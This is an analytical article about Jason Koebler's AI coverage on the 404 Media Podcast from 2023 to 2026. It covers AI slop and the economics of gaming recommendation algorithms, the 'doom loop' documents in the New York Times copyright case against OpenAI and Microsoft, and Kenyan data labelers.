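# Jason Koebler on AI in the 404 Media Podcast, 2023 to 2026

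## The podcast, its hosts and the place of AI in it

Jason Koebler is a technology journalist and one of the four founders of 404 Media, an independent technology news site. He was previously editor-in-chief of Motherboard, Vice's technology site, according to his 404 Media staff page, *Jason Koebler*. Since August 2023 he has regularly appeared on The 404 Media Podcast, a weekly show on which the site's reporters discuss stories they have just published. AI comes up most weeks. Koebler talks about what AI-made material is doing to social media, about the companies that sell AI tools, and about AI in newsrooms.

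Koebler founded 404 Media with Emanuel Maiberg, Samantha Cole and Joseph Cox, according to its home page. The four introduced the new company in the podcast's first episode, on 22 August 2023. The journalists own the company. Paying subscribers were its main source of money in the autumn of 2023, according to episode notes in its public podcast feed. Advertising brings in at least some of the rest. Many of the 2026 episodes in 404 Media's episode list open with a sponsor's message, most often for Incogni or Surfshark, which sell privacy services.

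A business like this has something to lose if AI products absorb its reporting and readers stop visiting the site. In *We Need Your Email Address*, Koebler (2024) explained why the site was asking readers for an email address, and the first reason in the summary is "AI stealing our work". The worry has also come up several times on the podcast. In June 2024 Maiberg described building, for $365.63, a ChatGPT-powered news site that copied the work of 404 Media, Wired and The Verge. In spring 2025, the subscribers' segment of 404 Media's *Cops Are Using AI Bots to Surveil People* dealt with the state of the company. Later that year, Koebler used the subscribers' segment of 404 Media's *The AI Exodus Begins* for what the notes call a rant about how AI will not save the media industry. None of this makes him wrong about AI and publishing, but he speaks on that subject as part-owner of an affected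 business, so his claims there need support from outside the company more than his claims about, say, Facebook spam do.

### How an episode works

The podcast's format has changed little since it began. 404 Media's *Ticket Scalpers, The New Frontier of AI Chat Bots*, from September 2023, describes a show in which the four hosts "go deeper" on a few stories from the previous week. In early November 2023 they added a third discussion at the end of each episode for paying subscribers only, and episodes still follow this pattern. *OpenAI Admits AI is Killing the Internet* (Cox, 2026) gives a typical running order. Koebler opens with his story about OpenAI and Microsoft court records, and after the break Maiberg explains how he put AI-generated music on a real band's Spotify page. Subscribers then get a segment on iLands, an AI agent platform described in the show notes as basically spam. The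 notes also link to the articles. In the winter of 2025–26 the weekly episodes ran from 41 minutes to an hour.

Interview episodes come out separately, usually on Mondays, with one host and one guest. Koebler's guests have included Cindy Cohn of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and Chris Gilliard, who writes about surveillance. Some interviews deal directly with AI, such as one from February 2026 with an official of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, whose members sort and correct the material used to train AI models.

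404 Media also releases its live shows on the podcast feed. The first big live show was a 2025 panel at the SXSW festival, *AI Slop Is Breaking the Internet as We Know It*, where Koebler, Cole and the writer Brian Merchant presented slop as a brute-force attack on social media algorithms. At 404 Media's second-anniversary party in New York, the hosts spent an evening taking reader questions. At the end of May 2026, Koebler and Cole appeared at the Los Angeles Central Library with two friends of the site, Dexter Thomas and Gita Jackson, and the recording came out on 20 July. Koebler has the most room to argue at length in the live shows, because they can stay on one subject for an hour, which weekly episodes almost never do.

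In the weekly episodes, the person who reported a story explains it, and colleagues react and ask questions. The notes are full of phrases like "Jason breaks down" and "Jason tells us". Most of what Koebler says about AI on the show is therefore commentary on an article he has already written. The documents and interviews are in the article, and the podcast adds emphasis, opinion and sometimes an account of how he got the story. A claim that appears in both counts as only one piece of evidence. The topics also depend on what is published that week, so if he doesn't mention some AI question for a month, that is little evidence of what he thinks about it.

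The people who question Koebler on the podcast are also his business partners. They can press him to be clear, and presumably do, but none of them speaks for Meta or OpenAI.

The show notes also need some care. Cox's byline is on the 2026 episode pages, and when the September notes describe OpenAI and Microsoft as "destroying the internet in all sorts of ways", the wording may match what Koebler said or be a sharper version of it. For subscribers-only segments, the public has only the notes and the linked article. For one such segment, Cox (2026), in *‘Reverse-Engineer Anything’ Is the Next Wave of AI Slop*, mentions that Cole and Koebler discussed the bankruptcy of the chatbot company Character.ai, and links to an article calling it the first domino of an AI bubble.

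### How often AI comes up, and who brings it

A rough count is possible from the public notes for 52 weekly episodes, in seven unbroken runs. Notes for the 2023 and 2024 runs, and for April 2026, come from the public feed. Those for November 2025 to February 2026 come from 404 Media's listing in a podcast app, which shortens them. For spring 2025, 404 Media's *Podcast* page gives mostly one-line summaries, as do the site's episode pages for autumn 2026.

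An episode counts if its title, summary or list of articles names AI, deepfakes, or an AI product or company. Facial recognition and data centers count only where the notes mention AI. Interviews, replays and live shows are excluded. A host leads a segment if the notes describe that host explaining it or identify the story as theirs.

| Run of weekly episodes | Episodes | Episodes with AI | AI segments led by Koebler |
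|---|---|---|---|
| 22 August to early November 2023 | 11 | 6 | 0 |
| 12 June to 17 July 2024 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Spring 2025 (summaries) | 12 | 9 | leaders mostly not given |
| 19 November to 24 December 2025 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 7 January to 25 February 2026 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| 8 to 16 April 2026 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 September to 23 October 2026 (summaries) | 7 | 6 | leaders mostly not given |

AI appears in 6 of 11 episodes in 2023, 3 of 6 in 2024, 12 of 18 in 2025 and 14 of 17 in 2026. It was a regular subject from the start, and by 2026 episodes without it were unusual. The figures are rough, because the 2024 episodes cover only six weeks of summer and shortened notes probably leave out a few segments. The count also includes episodes on AI-powered surveillance cameras, which have little to do with chatbots or slop, but excluding episodes that qualify only on such grounds would remove two at most. The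 2 October 2026 episode is not counted but arguably should be, since it has an item on Muse, which is treated as a kind of agent in the summary of a later episode, *I Spoke to an AI Fraud Kingpin* (Cox, 2026). That episode came out on 20 November, after the sample ends, and all three of its subjects involve AI.

The last column is more surprising. In the 33 episodes whose notes regularly list segment leaders, Cole led or shared nine AI segments and Maiberg eight, or nine counting a borderline segment on exposed data. Matthew Gault, a 404 Media reporter who joins the founders on some episodes, led four. Koebler led three, two of them about cameras made by Flock, which sells automated license plate readers. Only the third, in January 2026, was about generative AI, specifically Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. The notes list no leader for another six AI segments, and Koebler took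 part in at least some of them. For example, he, Cole and Maiberg were the only people on the show in June 2024 when they discussed AI pictures taking over Google's image search.

So Koebler is not the podcast's designated AI host, at least in these runs. But the count probably understates his role in the AI coverage, because it leaves out the live shows, where he talks most expansively about AI, and the two runs without regular credits. In spring 2025, he and Maiberg presented their story on Massive Blue, a company whose AI bots, sold to police, pose as protesters and children. Two episodes from autumn 2026 do have full notes, those of 25 September and 23 October, and he opened both with an AI story of his own.

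The notes show that the hosts loosely divide subjects among themselves. Cox covers hacking, phones and government surveillance, such as deleted Signal messages that the FBI recovered from an iPhone, or a tool that lets the immigration agency ICE monitor phones across whole neighborhoods. Cole covers sex, the adult industry and the people whom AI imagery harms. In 2023 she explained how people used unrestricted chatbots to explore their sexuality, and in early 2026 she explained what happens when someone makes an AI "nudify" account in your likeness. Maiberg covers subjects from video games to Wikipedia, and he has followed generative AI closely from the start. In October 2023 he reported that AI image detectors were casting doubt on real photographs of war.

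In the early episodes, Koebler mostly covered subjects other than AI. He explained ticket scalping (he had once been a scalper himself), a trademark fight among film photographers, and emails about food delivery robots that supplied footage to the Los Angeles police. By the winter of 2025–26 he was regularly covering Flock and Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company. In much of this work, as in his AI coverage, he is interested in how a system works and who makes money from it.

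The hosts' subjects overlap. Koebler discussed Grok on 7 January 2026, Maiberg and Cole discussed it a week later, and Cole returned to it in February. Cox, who seldom leads on AI in the sample, explained in October how the consulting firm Accenture had limited what its employees may spend on Claude, Anthropic's model.

### What "AI slop" means

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video from a prompt. AI slop is low-effort material made with it and published in bulk, usually for clicks or money. The term doesn't cover a single, carefully made AI picture or spam typed by hand. The usual example is "Shrimp Jesus", pictures of Christ made out of shrimp that spread on Facebook.

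Slop reaches most people through recommendation algorithms, which platforms use to choose what each user sees, largely by predicting their reactions. Koebler demonstrated this to the Los Angeles audience by opening the evening with a video drawn from his own Instagram feed. He thought most of the clips in it were AI-generated. Another panelist, whose feed was much less deranged, liked recordings of clacking keyboards and reported that AI versions had completely taken over that one topic.

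"Slop" meant kitchen waste for pigs long before anyone applied it to AI images, and it appears fairly late in the podcast's notes. When the hosts discussed mushroom-foraging guides on Amazon in September 2023, the notes called the books only "AI-generated", though they closely fit the definition of slop. The notes from the summer of 2024 refer to AI images and "AI click farms". By the spring of 2025, the podcast had an episode titled "AI Slop Summer", about an AI-generated summer guide printed by the Chicago Sun-Times. By October 2026, the site had a topic page, 404 Media's *AI Slop*, with 26 posts, one of which reported that LinkedIn had introduced a "Seems Like AI Slop" button.

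The meaning of "AI slop" has also been widening. The October 2026 episode on reverse engineering, or working out how a finished product was made, calls the practice the next wave of AI slop. Koebler's article on the subject has a milder headline, about a new Wild West of AI. Program code is text, so it just about fits the definition of slop, but people who rebuild a program generally want the result to work, so "low-effort" may not describe it well.

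Koebler does not claim to have coined "AI slop", according to Thomas, a journalist who had made a video about fake footage of the Los Angeles fires. In the transcript of the library show, 404 Media (2026), Thomas says that Koebler and 404 Media had "a really big hand" in people understanding the phrase, then tells Koebler he knows he doesn't necessarily think he created it. This is a friend's compliment in front of a friendly audience, so it is weak evidence of how much influence the site had. The episode titles support only the narrower claim that 404 Media took up the word and kept using it. Koebler did coin "zombie internet", his 2024 name for a Facebook where bots, spammers, AI images and real people all interact.

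## How Koebler explains the spread of AI slop

Koebler's explanation broadened. In early 2024 he was writing about people who make spam for money. By 2026 he was telling a live audience that spam had become the winning strategy across the whole economy.

### From TikTok spam to the zombie internet

In March 2024 Koebler looked into Instagram videos whose makers promised $10,000 a month from AI-assisted TikTok pages. 404 Media's *Inside the World of TikTok Spammers* describes celebrity clips running next to Minecraft footage, AI voices narrating "scary ocean" clips, and a second trade in selling templates, account-creation services and advice to the people who make these videos. The income came from YouTube advertising or from a TikTok program for longer, "high-quality" videos. AI influencers said the program was easy to game. According to the notes for *AI-Powered TikTok Hustlers*, the 404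 Media episode about the story, some of the hustlers "are making a killing". They may have been, but people selling tools or strategies have a reason to quote large figures.

A month later 404 Media published his story about Instagram accounts that stole videos from real models and sex workers, put an AI-generated face on them and sold subscriptions to the resulting "influencers". One account, with 94,000 followers, posted a woman's video two days after she published it. Koebler presented the story on *The Wild World of Fake AI Influencers*. By November 2024, 404 Media's *Inside the Booming 'AI Pimping' Industry* reported hundreds of such accounts.

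Facebook caught Koebler's attention in late 2023, when he saw some 50 versions of one photograph of a man kneeling beside a wooden dog he had carved. He described this to Paris Marx in *Facebook Is the Zombie Internet*, a 2024 interview on another podcast, Tech Won't Save Us. Many people took the flood of AI images as proof of the "dead internet theory", which holds that much of the internet consists of bots talking to bots. Koebler thought this left out the people. His best example, in a May 2024 article for 404 Media, is an AI-altered picture of a half-built wooden deck. Commenters whose profiles looked real, many of them apparently contractors or carpenters, argued over whether the middle joist was necessary. On stranger images, such as Jesus as an amputee in an Uncle Sam hat, he found few comments except "Amen" and "Happy birthday". He also found accounts that a human and a bot seemed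 to be using at once. For example, one woman wrote about her family in Greenlandic but commented on AI spam only in English.

Unlike the dead internet, the zombie internet has victims. Bots boost an image, the algorithm shows it to real people, and they spend time on it. The podcast describes Facebook as "even worse than dead" in the notes to 404 Media's *Facebook is the 'Zombie Internet'*.

The evidence suggests but doesn't prove that bots dominated the odder posts. Koebler messaged about 300 commenters and got four responses, one of them a thumbs-up that the sender then withdrew. He says he usually gets answers on Facebook, and that all five people he had contacted about AI spam on LinkedIn replied. But most of the Facebook commenters appeared to live in countries such as Thailand, Vietnam and Indonesia, and many real people there might ignore a message from an American they don't know.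 The repeated comments and long-dormant profiles are better evidence of bots than the lack of replies.

At this stage he was still guessing how spammers made money. He told Marx that they were probably building up pages to sell, or sending visitors to websites full of ads. By August he had found that Facebook itself was a more direct source of money.

### The brute-force argument

By March 2025 Koebler had a general theory that the makers of AI slop treat recommendation algorithms as their intended audience and attack them the way a hacker guesses a four-digit PIN, trying 0000, then 0001, then 0002, until one works. He makes this argument in 404 Media's *AI Slop Is a Brute Force Attack on the Algorithms*, which opens with an AI video of a creature turning into a spider and then into a giraffe. The video had 362 million views. Koebler, Cole and Merchant presented the argument on a panel in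 Austin on 10 March. According to 404 Media's summary, they also discussed labor and ways to fight back.

Koebler's explanation starts with how little time the videos take to make. He quotes emails from a 17-year-old YouTube marketer who claimed to turn out eight to ten short videos in under half an hour. Thomas found something similar when he investigated an account that posted fake videos of the Los Angeles fires, whose maker sold a guide to the business. *Inside the Economy of AI Spammers Getting Rich*, Thomas's 2025 article for 404 Media, describes a screen recording that came with the guide, in which a video goes from prompt to upload in seven minutes.

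Facebook also pays creators for attention. In 404 Media's *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From*, Koebler describes a Hindi video in which the YouTuber Gyan Abhishek tells viewers that Facebook pays $100 for 1,000 likes, and that American traffic is worth more. Abhishek also estimates that a picture with 700 likes earned $100, though at his stated rate it would have earned $70.

The algorithm also gives the maker feedback. If a video fails, its maker can drop the subject without understanding why it failed. Thomas told the Los Angeles audience that when the fires faded from the news, the Russian maker of the fire videos moved on to a video about a rumored ceasefire in Gaza. It flopped, and the account seemed to have gone back to cute animals.

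Koebler says that when one kind of AI slop succeeds, other spammers copy it. He calls the best strategy currently available the "meta", a term from gaming. In a passage quoted in *Elon Musk-Themed A.I. Slop*, he describes Facebook spammers moving from pictures of Jesus, dream homes and birthdays to inspirational posts about Musk.

The PIN comparison conveys how persistent slop makers are but understates how much they learn. A wrong PIN reveals almost nothing about the right one, whereas a video that does slightly better than the last gives its maker a clue about what works. But there are only 10,000 four-digit PINs, so someone who keeps guessing will eventually find the right one, while no number of videos guarantees a hit. Phones also lock after a few wrong guesses, whereas social media platforms mostly let slop makers keep posting, and some pay them to do it.

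A hypothetical example shows why even a tiny success rate can be profitable. Suppose a hit earns $100, a flop earns nothing and an hour of work costs $10. The times below are close to those in the marketer's emails, and the other numbers are assumptions.

| | AI video | Human-made video |
|---|---|---|
| Time per video | 3 minutes | 5 hours |
| Cost per video | $0.50 | $50 |
| Success rate needed to break even | 0.5% | 50% |
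| 1,000 videos with a 1% success rate | $500 profit | $49,000 loss |

Someone using AI can make 100 videos in the five hours it takes to make one without it. If each video has an independent 1 percent chance of becoming a hit, the probability that at least one does is about 63 percent.

Careful work should succeed more often than AI slop and earn more when it does. The YouTuber MrBeast follows this strategy. According to his leaked employee handbook, which Koebler quotes, he spent about five years studying what goes viral because each of his videos is too expensive to waste. But a careful video that costs 100 times as much as slop needs 100 times the expected return to match slop's rate of return.

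The AI side of the calculation is also sensitive to its assumptions. If each video takes seven minutes instead of three, it costs about $1.17, and a 1 percent success rate loses money. Lower living costs would make the business profitable again, which fits Koebler's finding that much of the trade is in countries like India, Indonesia and Vietnam, where small payouts go further. Willison (2024) notes in *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From* that Koebler tried the business himself and his page was unsuccessful. The theory would predict that any one page is likely to fail, but reporters mostly notice the ones that succeed.

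### From social media to the whole economy

Koebler made a much bigger claim at the Los Angeles live show on 31 May 2026, recorded in 404 Media's *How AI Is Destroying the Internet* (2026). He began with recipe websites, which used to pad their pages with life stories to rank higher on Google. Now, he argued, people fill pages with text so that OpenAI and Anthropic will scan it and it will turn up in chatbots' answers. Then he generalized: "The new meta is spam." A list of quotations published with the transcript credits this line to Cole, but it is almost certainly Koebler's. The next speaker, who covers the porn industry as Cole does, replies to "what you said about the recipe thing".

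The wider claim is weaker than the original. Brute force works where items cost almost nothing to make, attention brings in money and results come back quickly. Recipe sites probably meet those conditions, but much of Hollywood and publishing doesn't, and some of the panel's examples that evening count against the claim. A panelist, apparently Koebler, recalled AI-generated short films from the television maker TCL that were getting about 30 views each on YouTube. Jackson described an author who churns out AI romance novels that sell maybe 30 copies apiece. An author with enough titles might still make money this way, but those sales are little evidence that slop is beating human novelists. The panel's favorite success was *Backrooms*, a $10 million film that relied mainly on practical effects and, as Jackson recalled, took in $80 or $90 million in its opening weekend.

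### Platform payments or audience demand?

Koebler attributes the spread of AI slop mostly to money, and he has good evidence that money motivates the people who make it. Payment explains why someone in Russia would make videos about a fire in California. *How to Get Paid to Polarize on TikTok* (Hendrix, 2026), which introduces an investigation by the Spanish fact-checking group Maldita, similarly describes ordinary users exploiting recommendation systems for financial gain.

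Money does not explain which videos succeed, though. *AI as Entertainment* (2026) argues that people already enjoy AI-generated material, and mentions an AI country song that topped a US Billboard chart and Neuro-sama, an AI streamer whose videos routinely get millions of views. Neither is obviously slop, since a carefully maintained AI character is not low-effort work. Koebler said in Los Angeles that he doesn't really like what his feed shows him, but that some of it now strikes him as "not so bad". Cole has noticed that men who comment on AI-generated women often seem to know the women are AI-generated and want to join in anyway.

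*User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025), however, cites survey research in which 70 percent of respondents felt that AI content would harm the experience of social media. People can dislike slop in general and still watch it, so this finding doesn't show what they will click on.

The claim that slop is meant for algorithms and "not human beings" therefore goes too far. An algorithm that predicts reactions depends on people reacting, and the makers of slop know this. Abhishek tells his viewers that Indian audiences are emotional and will like and share pictures of suffering. Koebler can fairly say that the engagement data is unreliable. Renée DiResta and Josh Goldstein, who studied Facebook's AI spam at Stanford in 2024, found a hijacked page that gained 328,000 followers in a week. DiResta told Koebler that when pages gain 80,000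 followers overnight, those followers cannot be real people. A platform that treats such numbers as a measure of demand will overestimate how much people want the pictures.

### Old spam, made cheaper?

In the August 2024 article, Koebler calls Facebook's AI images an evolution of a spam economy that had existed for years. DiResta writes in *Shrimp, slop, spam* that spammers adopt new technology early because they are always looking for an edge. Scientific American's *The Slop Cycle* looks back over centuries and argues that new media tools regularly produce large amounts of rubbish, after which audiences adapt and some of the excess becomes art.

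When Marx asked him what was different this time, Koebler said that AI lets spammers avoid posting duplicates. Old-fashioned spammers repost pictures that have already gone viral, which he believes Facebook demotes. With AI, a spammer can make thousands of slight variations, each of which may count as new. He admitted that he was inferring this, since the algorithm is "a black box". His explanation is plausible, and it identifies an advantage that cheaper labor alone would not have given spammers.

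But Koebler attributes part of the change to a Facebook decision that had little to do with generative AI. Facebook had begun to imitate TikTok by filling feeds with posts from accounts that users didn't follow. Without that, a picture of shrimp Jesus posted from Vietnam would have had a much harder time reaching someone in Ohio. Koebler adds that pictures spread especially well in such a system because nobody has to read them.

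### How much of what people see is slop?

In the brute-force article, Koebler writes that he sees almost nothing real on Instagram Reels anymore. His feed is a poor sample because he has spent years looking at slop for work, and algorithms respond to that. In 2024 he deliberately liked AI images on a fresh Facebook account, and within hours they made up most of what it recommended, eventually at least 80 percent. On another new account, six of the first ten posts were AI spam before he had interacted with anything, which is better evidence but still a tiny sample. When Koebler was reporting on violent Instagram videos, Maiberg said in 404 Media's *Stunt Blogging and the Fuck It Paradigm* that it is hard to distinguish a widespread problem from one user's rabbit hole.

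Koebler's zombie internet article cites Mark Zuckerberg's statement to investors in spring 2024 that recommendations supplied about 30 percent of posts in the Facebook feed. This suggests that recommended slop could have made up at most about 30 percent of the average feed, not counting any slop shared by friends and followed pages. The same limit does not apply to feeds that consist almost entirely of recommendations.

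DiResta and Goldstein studied 120 pages that they selected because the pages were already posting AI images. They found that 46 had changed their names, often from names about a completely different subject. Because of how the pages were selected, the study doesn't supply the missing percentage.

In *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), the research group AI Forensics found only 13 posts with AI-generated imagery among Instagram's top results, significantly fewer than on TikTok. This is hard to reconcile with Koebler's description of his feed, although he was describing a personalized stream of Reels rather than top results. More than 80 percent of the AI content was photorealistic, so a casual viewer could easily not recognize it as AI-generated.

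*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), based on a sample of more than 5 million web pages, finds that the share containing AI-generated text rose from near zero before 2022 to almost 25 percent in August 2026. The increase was fastest on the pages least connected to the rest of the web, and the most central pages were the least likely to contain AI text. The share includes any page with some AI text, whether or not the page is slop or has readers.

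The other figures also don't show how much of what people watch or hear is AI-generated. *Dream machine* (2026) cites a report that 56.9 percent of new independent songs in China are AI-generated, but this doesn't measure how many people hear them. It also cites a Guardian report that AI channels spreading fake videos against Britain's Labour Party had 1.2 billion YouTube views in 2025, without giving that as a share of all viewing.

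These studies support Koebler's claim that slop makers produce enormous quantities and that some of it reaches enormous audiences. His stronger claim, that slop has almost entirely drowned out human work, describes his own feed better than anything they measured. Slop may still be displacing human work severely in particular niches. In 404 Media's 2025 episode *AI Slop Is Drowning Out Human YouTubers*, the hosts discussed how AI "Boring History" videos were making it harder to find histories that people had spent months researching.

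### What platforms have done, and what might work

Meta has often responded to Koebler's questions by deleting the content he asked about. After he sent links to the fake influencers, the company removed two accounts, offered no comment and pointed him to its plan to start labeling AI content in May 2024. Under the same plan, in July it would stop removing content solely for breaking its manipulated-video policy. Meta investigated the hijacked page with 328,000 new followers under its rules on spam and fake accounts, not under any rule about AI. Engadget's *Meta finally acknowledges that Facebook has a major spam problem* points out that Meta did not mention AI slop when it later announced a crackdown on Facebook spam.

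Koebler told Marx he had once been more sympathetic to Facebook. After spending two days at its headquarters in 2018, he thought that moderation was very hard and that the company was trying. By 2024 he thought the company was seeing what it could get away with.

Other companies have acknowledged the problem. YouTube's chief executive, for example, listed "managing AI slop" among the company's priorities for 2026. But most written policies do not address slop. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) examined 27 platforms that describe how they govern AI material, and found that the most common approaches were to apply existing content rules and to require disclosure or labels. The platforms also disagree on what needs a label. TikTok includes anything that AI generated or modified, while the art site Pixiv includes only work in which AI did all or most of the production. Enforcement is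 also inconsistent. AI Forensics found labels on only about half of the AI-generated content on TikTok and 23 percent of it on Instagram, apparently three posts out of 13.

Koebler has mostly proposed cultural remedies. In 2024 he told Marx that people should keep embarrassing companies that release half-finished AI products, seek out human work, and follow it through email, RSS and word of mouth. This advice is sensible, and it also suits a subscription news site. In Los Angeles he asked people to decide where their own line is, but conceded that algorithms and very powerful companies are making much of that choice for them.

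Cole is more hopeful. She expects AI content to plateau because it draws on human experience and because fans in the adult industry want a connection with an actual person. But she had also noticed that AI-generated women were being given friends and backstories to provide that connection, which is evidence against a plateau.

Thomas thinks individual refusal will fail. He argued that people resist AI only in the areas they care about, citing restaurant owners who are devoted to organic food but illustrate their menus with AI. When he asked the library audience what they would refuse, different people named music, books, films and software. He also cited a Christian polling organization's finding that 48 percent of practicing Christians would trust AI with their spiritual development. If people accept AI there, he reasoned, a roomful of objectors won't stop it, so change will probably have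 to come from legislation.

Koebler did not say what the law should require. Labeling AI content is a common proposal, and *User Negotiations* cites a study in which labels helped people recognize such content but barely changed what they thought of it. Koebler's explanation of how slop spreads suggests rules that make mass posting less effective or less profitable, such as limits on how often an account may post, or no payment for bulk uploads. These rules would also affect some people who post a lot without using AI. Identifiable victims of slop can already go to court. Ars Technica's *Women sue the men who used their Instagram feeds* (2026) reports on a lawsuit over AI porn influencers. One plaintiff, a woman from Scottsdale, Arizona, had used Instagram mainly to keep in touch with people close to her.

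## What AI companies say and how Koebler answers

AI companies talk about what their products can do for people. Koebler usually answers by asking where the material came from and what happened to the people who supplied it. Those are good questions to ask a company, though the answers can't establish how capable the product is.

### Google's answers and Reddit's jokes

In May 2024 Google began showing AI-written answers above its search results across the United States. Some were ridiculous, and the most famous recommended adding glue to pizza sauce, which came from an old joke on the discussion site Reddit. In an episode that year, *Google Somehow Got Even More Shit*, Koebler explained how data, especially from Reddit posts, ended up in the answers.

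Tracing an AI answer back to its source explains this kind of mistake well. On Reddit, a reader can see who posted a joke and how other people replied, but Google's answer left out those clues and presented the joke as advice. Still, Reddit also has patient explanations from mechanics and nurses. People shared screenshots of the glue answer and not of the answers that were fine, so those screenshots are poor evidence of how often Google was wrong.

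Google's best defense is that someone who wants a single fact can get it without opening five pages. But the people who wrote those pages lose a visitor, and by September 2026 Koebler could quote Microsoft staff who were worried about that.

### The "doom loop" documents

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023 for copying its articles without permission. Other publishers are suing too, including the Daily News group and Ziff Davis, which owns CNET and PCMag. In September 2026 both sides asked the judge, Sidney Stein, for summary judgment, a ruling without a full trial. A far less redacted version of the publishers' 92-page brief became public on 17 September. Koebler (2026) reported on it the same day in *‘Doom Loop’*, and he discussed it on the podcast the following week.

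Most of the striking lines concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which companies train on enormous amounts of text.

| Statement | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Millions of people will soon see the use of their work as "an astonishing theft of unprecedented proportions" | Brent Hecht, Microsoft's Director of Applied Science |
| Microsoft's AI content strategy "has started a 'doom loop'" | Internal Microsoft document |
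| Language models are "a product that destroys its supply chain" | Microsoft policy document |
| OpenAI is an "existential threat" to news publishers | OpenAI; Koebler names no individual |
| Users won't click on links, however prominent | OpenAI software engineer, in testimony |
| OpenAI is creating systems that "substitute for the labor" of the people who define culture | Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director |

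"Doom loop" is the Microsoft document's phrase for AI products that weaken the publishers whose work they depend on. The products need fresh articles to answer questions about the news. Once people have their answer, fewer visit the publisher, which then earns less and can pay for less reporting. Eventually the products have fewer good articles to draw on, which also hurts Microsoft.

Koebler calls Hecht an executive, but Constantin (2026), in *'The largest theft of labor in human history'*, points out that Hecht is a research scientist, not a board member or the chief executive. AV Club's *Microsoft execs admit AI news is unleashing a "doom loop" on journalism* attributes the doom loop passage to an unnamed executive, while Constantin and Koebler attribute it only to a document.

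The figures for lost clicks come from Microsoft's own data, but accounts of them differ. Koebler wrote that clicks from Bing, Microsoft's search engine, to news sites fell by more than 90 percent, which is at the upper end of the reported range. AV Club reports that the click-through rate for Times articles fell by 83 to 93 percent. Constantin reports that Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, cut click-throughs to news by up to 94 percent.

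A click-through rate is the share of people shown a link who click on it. If 10 in 100 people used to click, only 1 in 100 does after a 90 percent fall. A fall that large badly hurts a publisher's traffic from Bing, but Bing is much smaller than Google. If Bing had supplied 5 percent of a site's visits, losing 93 percent of them would reduce the site's total visits by a little under 5 percent. The figures are good evidence that AI answers stop people from clicking, but much weaker evidence of how many readers publishers have lost overall.

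### Did OpenAI "admit" anything?

Koebler called the filing "a real they-admit-it situation", and the podcast episode is titled "OpenAI Admits AI is Killing the Internet". But the doom loop document came from Microsoft. In the passages Koebler quotes, people at OpenAI predicted serious harm to publishers and creative workers, but none of them said AI was killing the internet.

In his line about an astonishing theft, Hecht is also predicting what millions of people will think. He came closer to Koebler's reading in a second document, where he called AI training perhaps the largest theft of labor in human history. Koebler's article omits the word "perhaps".

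"Admits" does have some basis in American law. In court, a company's opponents can generally use what its employees said about their work as evidence against it, and lawyers have traditionally called such statements admissions. The company can still argue that the employee was wrong.

The publishers' lawyers also chose the quotations. Koebler disclosed this and added that the brief consists largely of the executives' own words. Still, an employee who warns colleagues about a risk is doing something useful, and lawyers trying to win a case have little reason to dwell on what the colleagues did about it. PayAuthors' *News publishers' summary-judgment brief alleges Microsoft sold OpenAI a copy* (2026) calls a later version of the brief an allegation and notes that the court has not decided anything.

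Some of the allegations concern conduct, and those would matter more if the publishers proved them. The publishers say that an OpenAI researcher told Greg Brockman, a co-founder, about a "hack" for getting around the Times paywall, and that Brockman, in Koebler's account, replied "ah, nice". They also say that Microsoft secretly ran a crawler, a program that collects web pages, for OpenAI, and that OpenAI's software removed copyright notices from over 99 percent of the articles in the case.

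The companies' main defense is fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without the owner's permission. Courts consider four factors, including whether the new use transforms the original and whether it damages the original's market. OpenAI makes this argument in its *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), and Law360's *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use* reports that Microsoft takes the same position. The US government has backed both companies, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*.

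OpenAI also argues that its models hardly ever reproduce articles. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 cases of word-for-word copying, or about one per 830,000 conversations. The publishers' experts found similar or lower rates. This is strong evidence that ChatGPT doesn't routinely give away Times articles, but it doesn't address the doom loop, because a reader who gets a good summary in new words still has no reason to click through to the article.

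On 30 October OpenAI published excerpts from 20 supporting briefs. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the company left out the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit behind Wikipedia, which had asked to file a brief supporting neither side. Wikimedia thinks that training the models was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably isn't.

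Koebler's article would have benefited from this distinction. He presents theft and the doom loop as parts of one story, but the theft accusation is mostly about training on articles that publishers had already produced, while the doom loop comes from AI answers that replace visits to new articles. Stein could allow the training and forbid the answers. He had not yet ruled when Rijo wrote about the case in early November. Even a complete victory for OpenAI wouldn't refute the Microsoft document, because lawful copying can still ruin the people who did the reporting.

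### The workers behind the models

Koebler has also asked about suppliers other than publishers. In an interview released on 16 February 2026, he spoke with Michael Geoffrey Asia, a Kenyan data labeler and secretary general of the Data Labelers Association. According to 404 Media's notes, labelers often don't know what they are working on, and some pretend to be AI to train it.

Asia did that himself, according to Koebler's article from the following month, *'AI Is African Intelligence'*. He spent eight hours a day tagging pornography frame by frame, then started a second job as the human behind AI sex chatbots. He switched between personas as customers he believed were real, lonely people came online. He told Koebler that the work left him with insomnia and PTSD.

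Asia had studied air cargo management, but the pandemic had wrecked the industry by the time he graduated. He also owed about $17,000 for his child's cancer treatment. Koebler reports that Asia's first labeling job, at a company called Sama, paid around $240 a month. The work was drawing boxes around faces and describing videos for Meta projects. An employer could say that it gave Asia work when his own industry had none, and Asia more or less agrees that he had no alternative. He objects to the pay, the lack of mental health support for people who handle graphic material, and the nondisclosure agreements that stop workers from talking about it.

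Koebler's brute-force argument depends on AI material costing almost nothing to make. That cost is low partly because of workers who, by Asia's account, earn one cent per task. The interview also suggests that companies sometimes sell human conversation as software, although Asia never learned which company he was working for and had to infer what the job was.

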